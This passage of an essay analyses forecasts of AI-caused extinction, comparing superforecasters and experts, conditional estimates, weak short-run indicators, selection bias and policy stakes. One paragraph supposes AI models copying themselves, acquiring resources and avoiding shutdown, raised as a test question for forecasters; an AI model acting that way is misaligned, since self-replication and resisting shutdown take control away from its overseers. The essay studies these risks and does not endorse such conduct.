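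The participants' conditional forecasts suggest how large the correction might be. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or had transformed the economy as profoundly. Their median was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI in the same people's tournament forecasts. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 should raise their estimate about fourfold, to the edge of the range of small probabilities. AGI by 2030 might justify a larger increase, because it would leave 40 more years for something to go wrong. When the superforecasters were asked about extinction by 2200 instead of 2100, their median rose to 3 percent.

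There is also a good argument for not changing the estimate. A high score on a mathematics test shows what AI can do, but the dispute is mostly about what would happen afterwards. Karger told 80,000 Hours that in the later project with 22 participants, the sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. Someone who already expects such systems and still puts the risk at 0.1 percent has little reason to change that figure because AI won a gold medal earlier than expected.

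The timing of that progress could still matter to the sceptics. They gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the world's population, within 1,000 years, while the worried group gave 40 percent. If the sceptics' risk were the same every year, it would reach about 2.7 percent by 2100. The outcomes were not defined identically, but their estimate for that period was far lower, so they must expect most of the danger to come later. Evidence that AI is developing decades ahead of schedule would therefore weaken one of their main reasons for a low estimate.

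Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, and superforecasters sometimes expect it sooner than experts do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts of the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, were close to 90 percent, while the actual best score was nearer 80. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

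### Why short-run questions have not settled the dispute

A short-run question is evidence about the extinction estimates only if people with different estimates expect different answers. If two groups both give an outcome a 30 percent chance, its likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris accept that at least some of the tournament's questions therefore did not work as early warnings.

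This is compatible with the gap on the four AI questions. Those figures compare experts with superforecasters, not the most worried people with the least worried, and some superforecasters are worried while some experts are not.

The project with 22 participants tried to find better questions. Both sides looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and said how much each result would change their estimates. In the interview, Karger described the initial gap as about 25 percentage points. The best single question was expected to close about one point of it.

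One candidate question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. That finding would be useful because it would test one of their small probabilities and bear directly on the risk. But they forecast that it probably won't happen, and in that case their estimate would hardly change.

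Another question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; if not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Even a result in the experts' favour would only test forecasts of AGI's arrival, which is one step on the way to extinction.

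### The same test for estimates above one percent

The lack of a relevant record counts equally against the higher estimates. AI experts have not made a long series of 3 percent forecasts about comparable events. If they had made 20 such forecasts and none of the events had happened, the result would favour a true rate of 0.3 percent over 3 percent by only 1.7 to one. Their better forecasts of AI benchmarks are evidence that they understand how quickly AI is improving, but not that they can judge the chance that it kills everyone.

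An extinction estimate of 20 percent is not necessarily better supported than one below one percent. Forecasters do have records for estimates around 20 percent, but those records come from elections, conflicts and economic figures, and a person's calibration on them may not extend to extinction. Testers also cannot use the many past warnings that humanity was about to end, all of which have failed so far, because nobody would have been alive to record one that came true.

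The choice of participants may have raised the experts' median. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Of the experts who signed up, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. These are reasons to suspect a bias, but we can't tell its size from them. People may also join a movement concerned about AI because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing.

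Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were, and gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. That may be true, but someone who correctly believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would make the same pattern of forecasts. The sceptics' long-range forecasts also carry just as little risk of being proved wrong.

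The question format also casts doubt on both groups' estimates, since asking the public for odds after showing them examples of rare events lowered their answers by a factor of several hundred thousand. The error floor is another source of doubt, particularly for the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030, because even a very small chance that their reasoning is wrong could easily add more than that to the risk.

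Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base burdensome policies, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, on any of these numbers. They argue that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough. Tetlock and colleagues' reply to Taleb applies here too, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a judgement of the risk, even if it never states one.

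How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. With eight billion people alive, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million lives in expectation if the risk is 0.38 percent and 24 million if it is 3 percent, so a cheap precaution is worthwhile in either case. This may be why both groups, despite their disagreement, gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. The superforecasters' record also can't rule out a risk of one in a million, at which the same precaution would save 800 lives in expectation.
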